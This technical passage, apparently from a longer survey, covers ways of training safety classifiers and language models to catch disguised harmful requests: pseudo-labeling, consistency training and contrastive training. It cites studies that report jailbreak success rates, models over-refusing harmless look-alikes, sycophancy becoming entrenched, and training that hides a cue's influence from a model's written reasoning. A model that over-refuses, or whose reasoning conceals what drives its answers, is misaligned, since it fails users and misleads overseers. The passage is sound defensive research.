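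In tests on hallucination detection, averaging the two modes' scores kept most of the benefits of each. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain raised its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset of user messages. Newer models may well do better, but the 0.05% rate in the table is twenty times stricter than the 1% in these tests.

Methods that use no human labels face the same imbalance. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Training on these labels worked as well as training on true labels for judging math solutions and spotting common misconceptions. A set with the same label on every case would also be easy to predict, so the method adds logical constraints, such as that two different answers to a math problem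 can't both be right. Separate user messages have no obvious constraint of this kind to rule out labeling every message harmless, which would be 99% accurate in the example pool.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation methods, including one that repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. They used unbalanced data, such as a set of command sequences of which 99% were safe and the rest were malicious. No method did reliably well on this data.

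The second look could still help decide which messages people should read. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, it would produce 478 candidates, and reviewers who read them all would find 280 misses. In the earlier example, reading 750 of the highest-scoring unflagged messages found only 45 misses. With the second look, people would again have to label some messages, but fewer than one message in 200.

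### Hard, soft and weighted labels

A developer who trains directly on the pseudo-labels has to decide how to represent the uncertainty in each one. Suppose the second look gives a message a 70% chance of being harmful. With a hard label, the training target is "harmful". With a soft label, the target is 70%. With a confidence-weighted label, the target is "harmful", but the message gets 0.7 times the weight of a normal case.

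With cross-entropy, the pull on the detector's raw score is the target minus the detector's current probability, multiplied by the weight of the case.

| Label | Pull when the detector is at 30% | Pull when the detector is at 70% | Where the pull stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Soft | 0.40 | 0 | 70% |
| Confidence-weighted | 0.49 | 0.21 | 100% |

Giving a doubtful case a lower weight reduces its influence relative to other cases, but training still pushes the detector toward certainty on it. A soft label allows the prediction to remain uncertain. If the same detector produces the label from the same input, a soft label matches its existing prediction and has no effect, while a hard label still raises its confidence without adding information.

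Soft labels suit the 478 new positives if the scores are well calibrated. If the second look gave each of them a score near 59%, the detector would learn that messages like these are harmful about 59% of the time. But if the labeler's reasoning leads it to give its errors scores of 99%, the soft labels are nearly the same as hard ones.

Xie and colleagues found that hard and soft labels both worked well, with soft labels slightly better for images unlike the original training set. *SequenceMatch* (2023) trained FixMatch only on its low-confidence predictions, as soft labels, and got competitive results on CIFAR-10. This suggests that a strict cutoff discards useful cases, though the classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) trains a small classifier of true and false statements and softens its labels further by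 blending each soft pseudo-label with the classifier's current prediction. It also adds a loss term that penalizes confidence in targets that may be wrong.

### What to do with doubtful cases

After the second look, 98,772 messages remain without a "harmful" label, and 120 of them are misses. Marking them all harmless would mislabel only 0.12% of them, but the errors would be concentrated in the kinds of message the detector most needs to learn. Suppose 60 of the 120 use the same role-play disguise, and the second look recovered 20 others like them. The training set would then contain three "harmless" examples of the disguise for every "harmful" one, and the detector would probably learn to label such messages harmless.

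Adding so many negatives can also make the detector more lenient in general. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), on a family of safety classifiers, doubling the proportion of safe training examples compared with an even mix led the model to reclassify some borderline cases from unsafe to safe.

The two thresholds in the basic algorithm avoid some of this by leaving doubtful cases unlabeled. But many of the omitted messages are harmless ones that look suspicious, and the detector needs those to learn what not to flag. The thresholds also don't catch harmful messages that the detector confidently scores as "safe", because these fall below the lower threshold and enter training as "harmless". Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard gave confident "safe" scores to many of the harmful messages they missed.

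The Qwen team added a third label for doubtful cases. They split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, one more likely to flag examples than the other. Each pair then labeled the half it had not trained on, so that no model relabeled examples it might have memorized. When the two models in a pair disagreed, the team labeled the example "controversial". They then trained the final classifier on all three labels.

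Whoever deploys the classifier can then decide whether to treat "controversial" as unsafe or safe. The better choice depended on the test set. For the largest model, treating it as unsafe gave an F1 of 91.4 on the Aegis dataset, compared with 76.0 for treating it as safe. On ToxicChat, treating it as unsafe gave 68.9 and treating it as safe gave 82.8. So some doubtful cases are disagreements about what counts as harmful, which a more careful labeler can't resolve without a written policy.

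## Consistency training on plain and disguised versions of a case

Relabeling requires the developer to find missed cases among the unflagged messages, only 0.4% of which are harmful. Consistency training avoids this search because the developer writes the missed cases by disguising plain requests that the detector already catches.

### Matching the output

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the version that matches outputs, known as BCT, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They wanted GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a user suggesting a particular answer. They had the model answer each question without the cue, then trained it to give the same answer with the cue added.

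If *x* is the plain prompt, *x′* the disguised one and *y* the answer that the original model gave to *x*, the loss for one pair is

L(θ) = −log π_θ(*y* | *x′*)

Here θ stands for the model's current weights, and π_θ(*y* | *x′*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x′*. The loss is the same cross-entropy loss as in relabeling, with the old answer as the label. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the loss is a sum over tokens, and every word of a refusal affects it.

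For a classifier, if *p* is the original score on the plain message and *q* is the current score on the disguised one, the equivalent loss is

L = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

This is training on a soft label, except that the label comes from an easier version of the input.

Some of the effect of BCT could come from training a model further on its own answers. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a control model on plain prompts paired with its own answers. Before training, the suggested-answer cue made the model 23 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested wrong option. The increase was 16 points for the control and 3 points after BCT. For eight other types of cue absent from training, the average increase was 43 points before training, 38 for the control and 27 after BCT.

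The main experiment used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, placed at different points in the prompt, and reduced the effect of the other cues by 37%. Training with a single wording reduced it by only 20%. A developer who wants wider coverage should therefore probably write each disguise in many ways. Half of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions with the model's own answers, to preserve its general behavior.

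### Matching the activations

Irpan and colleagues developed activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model to process the disguised prompt as it processed the plain one. To check first that this could help, they copied a small model's activations from the plain prompt over its activations on a version with a misleading cue. The model then avoided the answer the cue suggested 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied only one layer, the rate was 65%.

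Copying requires the plain version of every incoming prompt, which a deployed model doesn't have. ACT instead changes the weights so that the model produces similar activations by itself:

L(θ) = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*(θ, *t*, *l*, *x′*) − sg[*h*(θ₀, *t*, *l*, *x*)]‖²

Here, *h*(θ, *t*, *l*, *x*) is the vector of activations after layer *l* at token position *t* when a model with weights θ reads prompt *x*. θ₀ are the original weights, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors. sg means "stop gradient", so training treats what is inside the brackets as a constant.

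The positions *t* cover only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. This shared suffix contains the whole request if the disguise only adds a role-play before it, but may contain little more than the prompt's closing marker if the disguise adds text at the end. Matching at every position made the models behave erratically in early experiments, so Irpan and colleagues accepted this restriction. ACT still reduced jailbreaks that end with added text, but it has almost nothing to match when a disguise completely rewords the request.

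### Why the target has to stay fixed

Suppose a detector gives the plain message a score of 0.95 and the disguised message 0.30, and flags anything above 0.80. If the loss were the squared difference between the two current scores, any two equal scores would minimize it. Training could raise the lower score, reduce the higher one, or do both. If it moved both scores by the same amount, they would meet at 0.625 and the detector would miss both messages.

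BCT and ACT avoid this by taking the target from the original weights and never updating it, so training can reduce the loss only by bringing the disguised message closer to the plain one. This doesn't require a second copy of the model. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, train a small set of add-on weights and switch them off whenever they need the original model's activations.

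Even with a fixed target, the plain message's score can change, because the same weights process both messages. The developer can also train on the plain message with the same target, or at least check afterwards that the detector still catches it.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, show what can happen when the versions share a target. They studied six open safety classifiers that judge language models' responses, and used a small language model to paraphrase each response. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the responses that a classifier confidently scored as unsafe, but for less than 1% of those it confidently scored as safe. Correct "unsafe" verdicts were therefore much easier to reverse than correct "safe" ones, though the figures for unsafe responses probably rest on few cases.

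They then trained the classifiers to give every version of a response the same score. Training toward the average of the original scores made the verdicts more stable, but mostly by pushing scores toward "safe". Some of the trained classifiers no longer scored anything as confidently unsafe, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by about 1%.

Their solution sets the target based on the spread of scores in each set. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target moves toward the unsafe majority. If a few look much less safe, it moves toward the safe majority. If the spread is balanced, it leans slightly toward "unsafe". This target raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points in five of the six classifiers and barely changed it in the sixth. The evidence is useful because it comes from actual classifiers and the method needed no safety labels. But accuracy alone doesn't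 show whether the classifiers missed fewer unsafe responses.

The adjusted target would also fail when a detector catches a plain message but misses, say, six disguised versions of it. Most of the scores would be on the safe side, so a target that follows the majority would train the detector to miss the plain message too. Fixing the target to the plain message's score uses information that the scores don't contain, which is that the plain version is the easiest to judge.

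### Results on disguised harmful requests

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model they ran without written reasoning. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised them with role-play, added text or long lists of harmless requests. They kept a pair of plain and disguised requests only if the original model refused the plain one and answered the disguised one, so each pair contained one request the model had caught and one it had missed. This left between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model.

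For comparison, they tried two other kinds of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but also makes the model's harmful answer to the disguised request less likely. "Stale data" training uses refusals from an older model, here Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The tests measured attack success, the share of disguised harmful requests that the model answered, on two sets of requests. The researchers made one set by applying jailbreaks to ClearHarm, a collection of clearly harmful requests. The other came from people's jailbreak attempts in WildguardTest. Two further sets, XSTest and WildJailbreak, contained harmless requests that look harmful. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

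| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Stale data | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

On average over the two safety tests, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against the model trained with BCT, which answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. With ACT, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time, and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. Using both methods together gave almost the same result as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues guess that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe prompts with high precision but low recall.

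BCT made the model catch many requests it had missed, but it also raised the average refusal rate on harmless look-alikes from 6.2% to 24.5%. Lowering a classifier's threshold has the same two effects, and the study doesn't compare the models at an equal false-alarm rate. The tests also mix familiar and new jailbreaks, so the averages don't show how much of the gain came from new kinds of disguise.

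The increase in refusals of harmless requests is also uncertain. The two benign sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, and the 95% interval for BCT's average runs from 66.5% to 83.8%. A language model classified each answer as a refusal or not. On a deliberately difficult sample, the researchers agreed with its labels for harmless requests 79% of the time, compared with 91% for its labels for unsafe answers. They also chose training settings using a combined safety and helpfulness score, and some other settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

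The ranking of methods changed from model to model. On Gemma 2 27B, ACT cut ClearHarm attack success from 71.3% to 13.5% without reducing the share of harmless requests answered. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT reduced attack success from 88.8% to 33.7%, while training on stale data reduced it to 3.9%. A model's own refusals are therefore not always better training material than another model's. Their practical advantage is that they follow the developer's current policy, because the developer generates them anew for each model.

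Irpan and colleagues warn that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe if it behaves badly on the plain prompts. Their filter was meant to prevent this. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that consistency methods tended to increase sycophancy in models already trained to be sycophantic.

### Training on fresh answers

BCT trains on a fixed set of refusals, which a model can partly memorize. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* replaces them with answers that the model writes during training. At each step, the current model answers the disguised prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the plain prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The training signal for token *t* is

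δ_t = log π_θ(*y_t* | earlier tokens, *x′*) − log π_T(*y_t* | earlier tokens, *x*)

where π_θ is the model in training and π_T is the frozen copy. If the current model starts to comply with a disguised harmful request, the frozen copy, which has read the plain request, usually gives those words a low probability. The difference is then large, and training makes such an answer less likely.

Across three models, the average rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with this method and to 11.2% with BCT. On a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, almost no attacks succeeded against either method. The results differed when the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. The attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of the held-out harmful behaviors for two Qwen3 models trained with BCT, compared with 0% and 1% for the same models trained on fresh answers.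 This test is closer to a real attack, because a real adversary can keep changing the disguise until one works.

Training on fresh answers also did less damage to the model's other abilities. After jailbreak training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, while the model trained on fresh answers kept much more of its ability. The main drawback is the extra computation, since every step requires new answers from one copy of the model and a pass through the other. The method also depends on the frozen copy responding correctly to the plain prompt.

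### Cues that still work but go unmentioned

Training a model to match a whole answer can also teach it not to mention a misleading cue. BCT trains the model to repeat its answer to the plain question when the cue is added, and that answer never mentions the cue because the plain question doesn't contain one. If the cue still influences some answers, people reading the model's reasoning are less likely to notice.

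*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B to resist a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The researchers then counted how often responses mentioned a cue, using only questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the wrong option. BCT substantially reduced these mentions in both models, for the cue used in training and on average for five others. Control models trained only on plain prompts mentioned cues about as often as the untrained models, so the drop came from matching answers across the two versions.

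This matters for detectors that reason in writing, because a reviewer may rely on the reasoning to see why a model judged a disguised request to be harmless. However, the experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, and it remains to be tested whether the same happens with harmful requests.

The paper's alternative is rate matching, which compares how often a behavior occurs and ignores the rest of the answer. The developer samples *N* answers to each prompt and marks each answer *T* = 1 if it shows the behavior, such as a refusal, and *T* = 0 if it doesn't. The rate for prompt *x* is

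*p_x* = (number of answers with *T* = 1) / *N*

Reinforcement learning then gives each answer to the disguised prompt the reward

*r* = −(*p_x* − *p*_ref) × (*T* − *p_x*)

where *p*_ref is the rate for the plain prompt. Suppose a model refuses the plain request 95% of the time and the disguised one 30% of the time. A refusal of the disguised request earns 0.65 × 0.70, or about +0.46. An answer that complies earns 0.65 × (−0.30), or about −0.20. As the two rates get closer, both rewards shrink toward zero. The wording of the refusal has no effect on the reward, so the model remains free to mention the disguise.

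If the model complies with a disguised request in all *N* samples, the formula gives every answer a reward of zero, because *T* and *p_x* are both zero. Rate matching can therefore make an occasional refusal more frequent, but it can't directly teach a model to refuse a disguise that it never refuses. BCT can teach this because it supplies the refusal.

The reference rate can also drift, since the developer measures it on the current model. An optional reward pulls the rate for the plain prompt back toward its value before training. The researchers didn't need this for their multiple-choice questions, but a developer working with refusals probably would. A symmetric version pulls all prompts toward their average rate. In the example, this would bring back the problem of scores meeting in the middle.

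BCT reduced cue-following more than rate matching did on the cue used in training. On the five other cues, both methods worked about equally well for Llama. For GPT OSS 20B, rate matching reduced cue-following on those cues on average, while BCT made no significant difference because it considerably increased following of one type of cue. Rate matching largely preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, although mentions fell significantly for GPT OSS 20B on the cue used in training.

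Rate matching needed 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT. But it sampled 128 answers to each version of each question, or 16,384 answers in total. It therefore suits cases where good pairs are scarce and sampling many answers is practical.

### Which changes leave the label intact

All of these methods assume that the plain and disguised versions deserve the same verdict. Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to filter out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and tested the filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the filter accepted as equivalent, 64% had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Accepting only the pairs with the highest model confidence raised this to 92%, but kept less than 7% of the pairs that qualified. The filter may do better on real paraphrases, since most should already be close in meaning.

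Meaning can easily shift, as in one of their own examples, where "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which sounds like routine security advice. Training a classifier to score these two alike could make it worse.

Another risk with harmful requests is that keeping only the pairs where the model answers the disguised version also selects versions that have lost their harmful intent, which the model should answer. The developer can separate these from real misses by checking whether the response would also answer the plain request.

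Added context can also justify changing the verdict. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training teaches models to ignore only misleading cues. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions with four methods: BCT, ACT, rate matching, and a method that matches attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others). All four reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Two BCT variants whose targets depended on whether the cue was correct mostly weakened the training effect and did not make it selective.

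For a detector of harmful requests, the equivalent of a correct cue would be context that makes a suspicious request legitimate. For example, a developer who trains a model to ignore a user's stated profession should expect it to ignore the profession even when it matters. Developers should leave such context out of the training pairs unless it never changes the verdict under the policy.

The cue's position also mattered. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the cue-following. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work for cues at the end too, but on Llama this halved the benefit for cues at the beginning. Disguises in training should therefore vary in position as well as wording, and the tests should include positions that training didn't cover.

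### What to match

Matching the output is the simplest choice for a classifier that outputs a single score. It needs no access to activations, and the classifier produces no written reasoning that the training could distort.

Choosing between output matching and internal matching is harder for language models. Gautam and colleagues compared output matching (BCT) with three kinds of internal matching on several types of failure. Output matching worked best when the problem ran through the whole answer. For example, it completely blocked an attack that supplies the first words of the model's reply in their tests. Internal matching had almost nothing to correct there, because the prompt is the same with and without the attack. It did better on sycophancy and on jailbreaks that wrap a request in extra text.

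The jailbreak result conflicts with that of Irpan and colleagues, who found BCT much stronger than ACT. Even with the same model, Gemma 3 27B, and the same ClearHarm requests, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT reduced attack success from 76.4% to 11.0%, while Gautam and colleagues measured 49% before BCT and 51% after. The studies used different jailbreaks and training setups, so a developer can't assume that either result will carry over and should try more than one method.

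Consistency training can do harm if it trains a model to match the wrong behavior. When Gautam and colleagues trained the same model to stay calm and keep helping after repeated rejection, the success rate of attacks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, when a harmful request calls for the opposite.

The four methods in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues may also differ less than their losses do. After training with any of them, most of the remaining errors still passed through the same small group of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). The training weakened the cue's influence but did not remove the mechanism behind it.

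### Protecting benign look-alikes

If every disguised prompt in the training data ends in a refusal, the model can reduce its loss by refusing any prompt that looks disguised. The pairs that Irpan and colleagues used had this property, which may explain some of the extra refusals.

Even a modest increase in refusals can matter in ordinary traffic. Suppose 2% of the 98,850 harmless messages in the example pool look as suspicious as the benign test prompts. If refusals of those messages rose from 6.2% to 24.5%, as they did with BCT on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the detector would produce about 360 more false alarms. The original detector produced only 150, and training could recover at most 400 misses.

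The developer can reduce this over-refusal by putting harmless requests into the same disguises and training the model to answer them as it answered the plain versions. Some role-plays would then contain harmful requests and others harmless ones, so the model would have to read the request itself. Chua and colleagues used the same principle when they made each training cue suggest a randomly chosen option. The cue was sometimes right, so the model couldn't succeed by always avoiding the suggested answer. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless examples would address the over-refusal, though they left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

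The harmless examples need as much variety as the harmful ones. Pinneri and Louizos tested their six trained classifiers on responses rewritten in unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six had become less likely to change their verdict on responses they had confidently judged unsafe, but three had become more likely to change it on responses they had confidently judged safe. For one of those three, the rate rose from 19% to 27%.

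## Contrastive training on pairs of detected and missed cases

Activation consistency training brings a disguised request closer to its plain version, but nothing in its loss keeps harmless messages away, so a harmless message in the same disguise can also drift toward the refused requests. Contrastive training moves the representation of a missed case toward those of hits and also away from those of similar harmless messages.

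### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced the standard loss for cases with class labels. It compares the cases in a batch, the group that the model processes in one training step. The loss for case *i* is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(*z_i* · *z_p* / τ) / Σ_{a in A(i)} exp(*z_i* · *z_a* / τ) ]

- *z_i* is the representation of case *i*, scaled to length one.
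- *z_i* · *z_p* is the dot product of two representations, which measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
- P(i) is the set of other cases in the batch with the same class label as case *i*, called its positives, and |P(i)| is their number.
- A(i) is the set of all other cases in the batch. Those with a different label are the negatives.
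- τ is the temperature, a positive number. A lower temperature exaggerates differences in similarity.

The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to zero, when a positive is much more similar to case *i* than anything else in the batch is. Papers on contrastive training call case *i* the anchor, whether or not a detector has judged it. When training a detector, the natural anchor is a hit, which fits both senses of "anchor".

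Suppose a batch contains a hit, a missed case and a harmless look-alike. The hit has a similarity of 0.2 to the missed case and 0.6 to the look-alike. At a temperature of 0.1, the hit's loss is

−log [ e² / (e² + e⁶) ] = log(1 + e⁴) ≈ 4.02

If the two similarities were reversed, the loss would be log(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.02. According to the gradient that Khosla and colleagues derive, the pull on the hit's representation toward the missed case and the push away from the look-alike are both about 55 times stronger with the original similarities than with the reversed ones. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model currently gets wrong. A higher temperature weakens this effect. At 0.5, the two losses would be 1.17 and 0.37.

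The contrastive loss arranges representations but doesn't classify examples, so Khosla and colleagues first train the network with it, then freeze the network and fit a linear classifier on top. A developer who rearranges a detector's representations likewise has to retrain, or at least recheck, the layer that turns them into a score.

### Correct-N-Contrast

The loss does not specify which cases to put in a batch. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) chooses them using an earlier model's mistakes, and is the clearest early statement of the idea behind pairing detected cases with missed ones.

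One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, and in 95% of them the background matches the type of bird. An ordinary classifier scored 97.3% on average but only 62.6% on the worst group, where a group is a combination of bird type and background. It had learned to rely partly on the background. The method uses this flaw in two stages.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the true class labels, with enough regularization to stop it from memorizing them, and record its predictions. It often calls a waterbird on land a landbird, so its prediction serves as a guess about the background. On Waterbirds this guess was right 94.7% of the time.
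2. Train a new model on selected pairs. The positives for each anchor have the same class but got a different prediction from the first classifier. The negatives have a different class but got the same prediction.

For a waterbird on water, the positives are mostly waterbirds on land and the negatives are mostly landbirds on water. The background is misleading in both comparisons, so the model has to rely on the bird itself. The full training loss is a weighted average of the contrastive loss and ordinary cross-entropy on the true labels.

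For a detector that relies on blunt wording, the same rule would give these pairs.

| Anchor | Pull toward | Push away from |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Misses | False alarms |
| Miss | Hits | Harmless messages not flagged |
| False alarm | Harmless messages not flagged | Hits |
| Harmless message not flagged | False alarms | Misses |

Zhang and colleagues also prove why closer representations should help the worst group. They define the alignment loss of a class by taking two of its groups and averaging the distance between every case in one and every case in the other. If there are more than two groups, they use the pair with the largest average. For each class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

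worst-group loss − average loss ≤ *B* × *C*₁ × (alignment loss) + max over *g* of *C*₂ × √(8 log(|G|/δ) / *n_g*)

*B* limits the size of the weights in the final layer, *C*₁ limits how quickly the loss changes with the model's output, and *C*₂ is the largest possible loss. |G| is the number of groups in the class, and *n_g* is the number of training cases in group *g*. The first term arises because a final layer with limited weights can't give very different scores to nearly identical representations.

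The theorem limits only the gap. A model that gave every message the same representation would have no gap but could not detect anything, which is why the cross-entropy term matters. The bound is also weak for rare groups. For two groups and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.86 × *C*₂ with only the 40 disguised messages that the example detector catches, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With all 400 disguised messages, it would be 0.27 × *C*₂.

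The method worked well on images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labeled by hair color, and only 6% of those labeled blond show men. Zhang and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 81.1% to 88.8%. Their detailed results list 81.5% for Just Train Twice, which retrains on extra copies of the first model's errors, and 85.3% for the best earlier method, 3.5 points below theirs. Across four datasets, their method beat Just Train Twice by an average of 3.6 points.

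Most of the improvement comes from how the pairs are chosen. When Zhang and colleagues used the same loss but picked pairs by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, within the margin of error of the ordinary classifier's. With the full rule for picking pairs, it was 88.5%.

The fourth dataset, online comments labeled toxic or not, is the closest to the task of detecting harmful messages. Its groups are based on which demographic identity a comment mentions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.9%, slightly below Just Train Twice's 69.3%. But average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.7%, while Just Train Twice kept it at 91.1%.

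Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the method depends on the first model's predictions, using digits in which color was the misleading feature. They started with the true colors instead of predictions, then replaced a growing share of those colors at random.

| Share replaced | Worst-group accuracy, Correct-N-Contrast | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.6% | 78.4% |
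| 1% | 76.5% | 70.2% |
| 10% | 61.3% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 53.2% | 43.6% |

Correct-N-Contrast held up better but still lost 27 points, even though its class labels were true throughout. It infers only the surface feature, whereas a self-training detector has to infer whether each case belongs to the target class.

### When the class labels are guesses too

The class labels must come from a source other than the detector's own predictions, such as the slower second look described earlier. A positive must have the same class as the anchor but a different prediction, so if the predictions were also the labels, the pairing rule would produce no pairs.

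Labeling errors compound when the developer forms pairs. Of the 750 messages the detector originally flagged, 80% are harmful. Of the 478 that the second look relabeled at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, 59% are harmful. If the developer draws one message from each set, both are harmful only 47% of the time. In another 45% of pairs, one message is harmful and the other harmless, and training pulls them together, which brings harmless messages into the harmful cluster. Other messages in the same style, such as ordinary security questions, may move there too, even if they were never in the training data.

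Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise*, derive how quickly this damage grows. With two equally common classes and a random share γ of wrong labels, the expected contrastive loss is

(1 − 2γ)² × (loss with true labels) + 4γ(1 − γ) × (loss with positives drawn at random)

If 20% of labels are wrong, the true-label loss has a weight of 0.36. The other 0.64 is the weight on a loss that matches cases with random ones, which teaches the model nothing about the classes. These weights are only a rough guide, because a detector's mistakes are not random and its classes are far from equal in size.

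On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a model trained with the standard contrastive loss fell from 93.1% with clean labels to 87.1%, 80.5% and 61.8% when 20%, 40% and 60% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary cross-entropy gave 85.2%, 78.9% and 72.0%, so contrastive training was slightly more accurate at the two lower noise levels but about 10 points less accurate at the highest.

Wrong pairs can also gain influence as training continues. *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) reports that the loss helps mainly early in training, after which wrongly labeled examples dominate. This fits the gradient in the worked example. The pull on correct pairs fades as they become similar, while a wrong pair that stays far apart keeps its strong pull. A disguised miss also starts far from the hits, so the loss treats it like a mislabeled harmless message.

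The usual fixes rely on similarity or confidence. Cui and colleagues add a term that gives extra weight to the positive most similar to the anchor, which raised accuracy at 60% noise from 61.8% to 80.9%. *Selective-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) applies the supervised loss only to pairs it selects as confident, reasoning that better pairs and better representations improve each other. For a detector, both fixes would probably favor misses that already resemble hits, so a miss with a similarity of 0.2 to the nearest hit would have little or no influence.

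### Misses among the negatives

The opposite mistake is to use a miss as a negative, which pushes it further from the hits. *LaSSL* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which combines contrastive training with pseudo-labels, shows how this can happen. The method measures how far two predictions agree by multiplying their probabilities for each class and adding the products. If the detector gives a hit a 95% chance of being harmful and a miss a 10% chance, the agreement is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. When the agreement is below a chosen threshold, the method treats the two cases as belonging to different classes and pushes them apart.

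Zhao and colleagues reduce the problem by blending each prediction with the labels of nearby cases. They reached 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four human labels per class. But blending can correct a missed case only if it already lies near some detected cases, and a disguised case that the detector confidently misjudges may not.

Drawing negatives at random from the unflagged messages can still push misses away from hits, even though only 0.4% of those messages are misses. A batch with 1,000 such negatives would contain about four misses, but the push on a negative grows exponentially with its similarity to the anchor, so training pushes hardest on the misses that most resemble a hit. Suppose the anchor is a hit, and the four misses have a similarity of 0.6 to it while the 996 harmless messages have 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, each miss gets 148 times the push of a harmless message, and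 the four together get 37% of the total.

Deliberately choosing difficult negatives makes this worse. A developer looking for harmless look-alikes would be most likely to pick the highest-scoring unflagged messages, and in the earlier example, 300 of the top 5,000 (6%) were misses.

### Contrast in recent safety classifiers

Developers of safety classifiers have mostly avoided these problems by taking their labels from existing datasets or assigning them when they generate each example. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) wanted a classifier that recognizes the same harm in a user's prompt, a model's response, a longer conversation, or a log of actions by one or several AI agents. They started with 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets, whose labels come at least partly from human annotators, and used a language model to rewrite each case in the formats it lacked.

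The positives for a case are its own versions in other formats that have the same label. Every other case is a negative, including other harmful ones. Contrastive training therefore doesn't gather all harmful cases into one cluster, and the detector has to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless from a separate classification loss. This avoids having to guess whether two different cases belong together. A pair is wrong only if the rewriting changed the label the case should have.

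A third loss term adjusts the model's confidence. The resulting model, UniGuard, has 0.6 billion parameters and started from a small Qwen3Guard classifier. Pham and colleagues tested it on one benchmark of agent logs and two in which the model must judge whether content breaks a policy given in the input.

| Training | Average F1 on the three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 23.6 |
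| Classification loss | 55.7 |
| Classification and confidence losses | 48.2 |
| Classification and contrastive losses | 69.2 |
| All three losses | 68.7 |

Ordinary training on the rewritten cases produced 32 points of the 45-point total gain, and adding the contrastive loss to that training raised the score by another 13.5. Removing the contrastive loss from the full method lowered the score by 20.5 points. Two simpler ways of bringing the versions together, a consistency loss and a triplet loss (which compares one positive with one negative), remained competitive. On benchmarks of ordinary prompts and responses, F1 fell by only 0.35 on average. The classifier thus covered new formats, but there was no sign that it caught more of the requests it had missed in the old ones.

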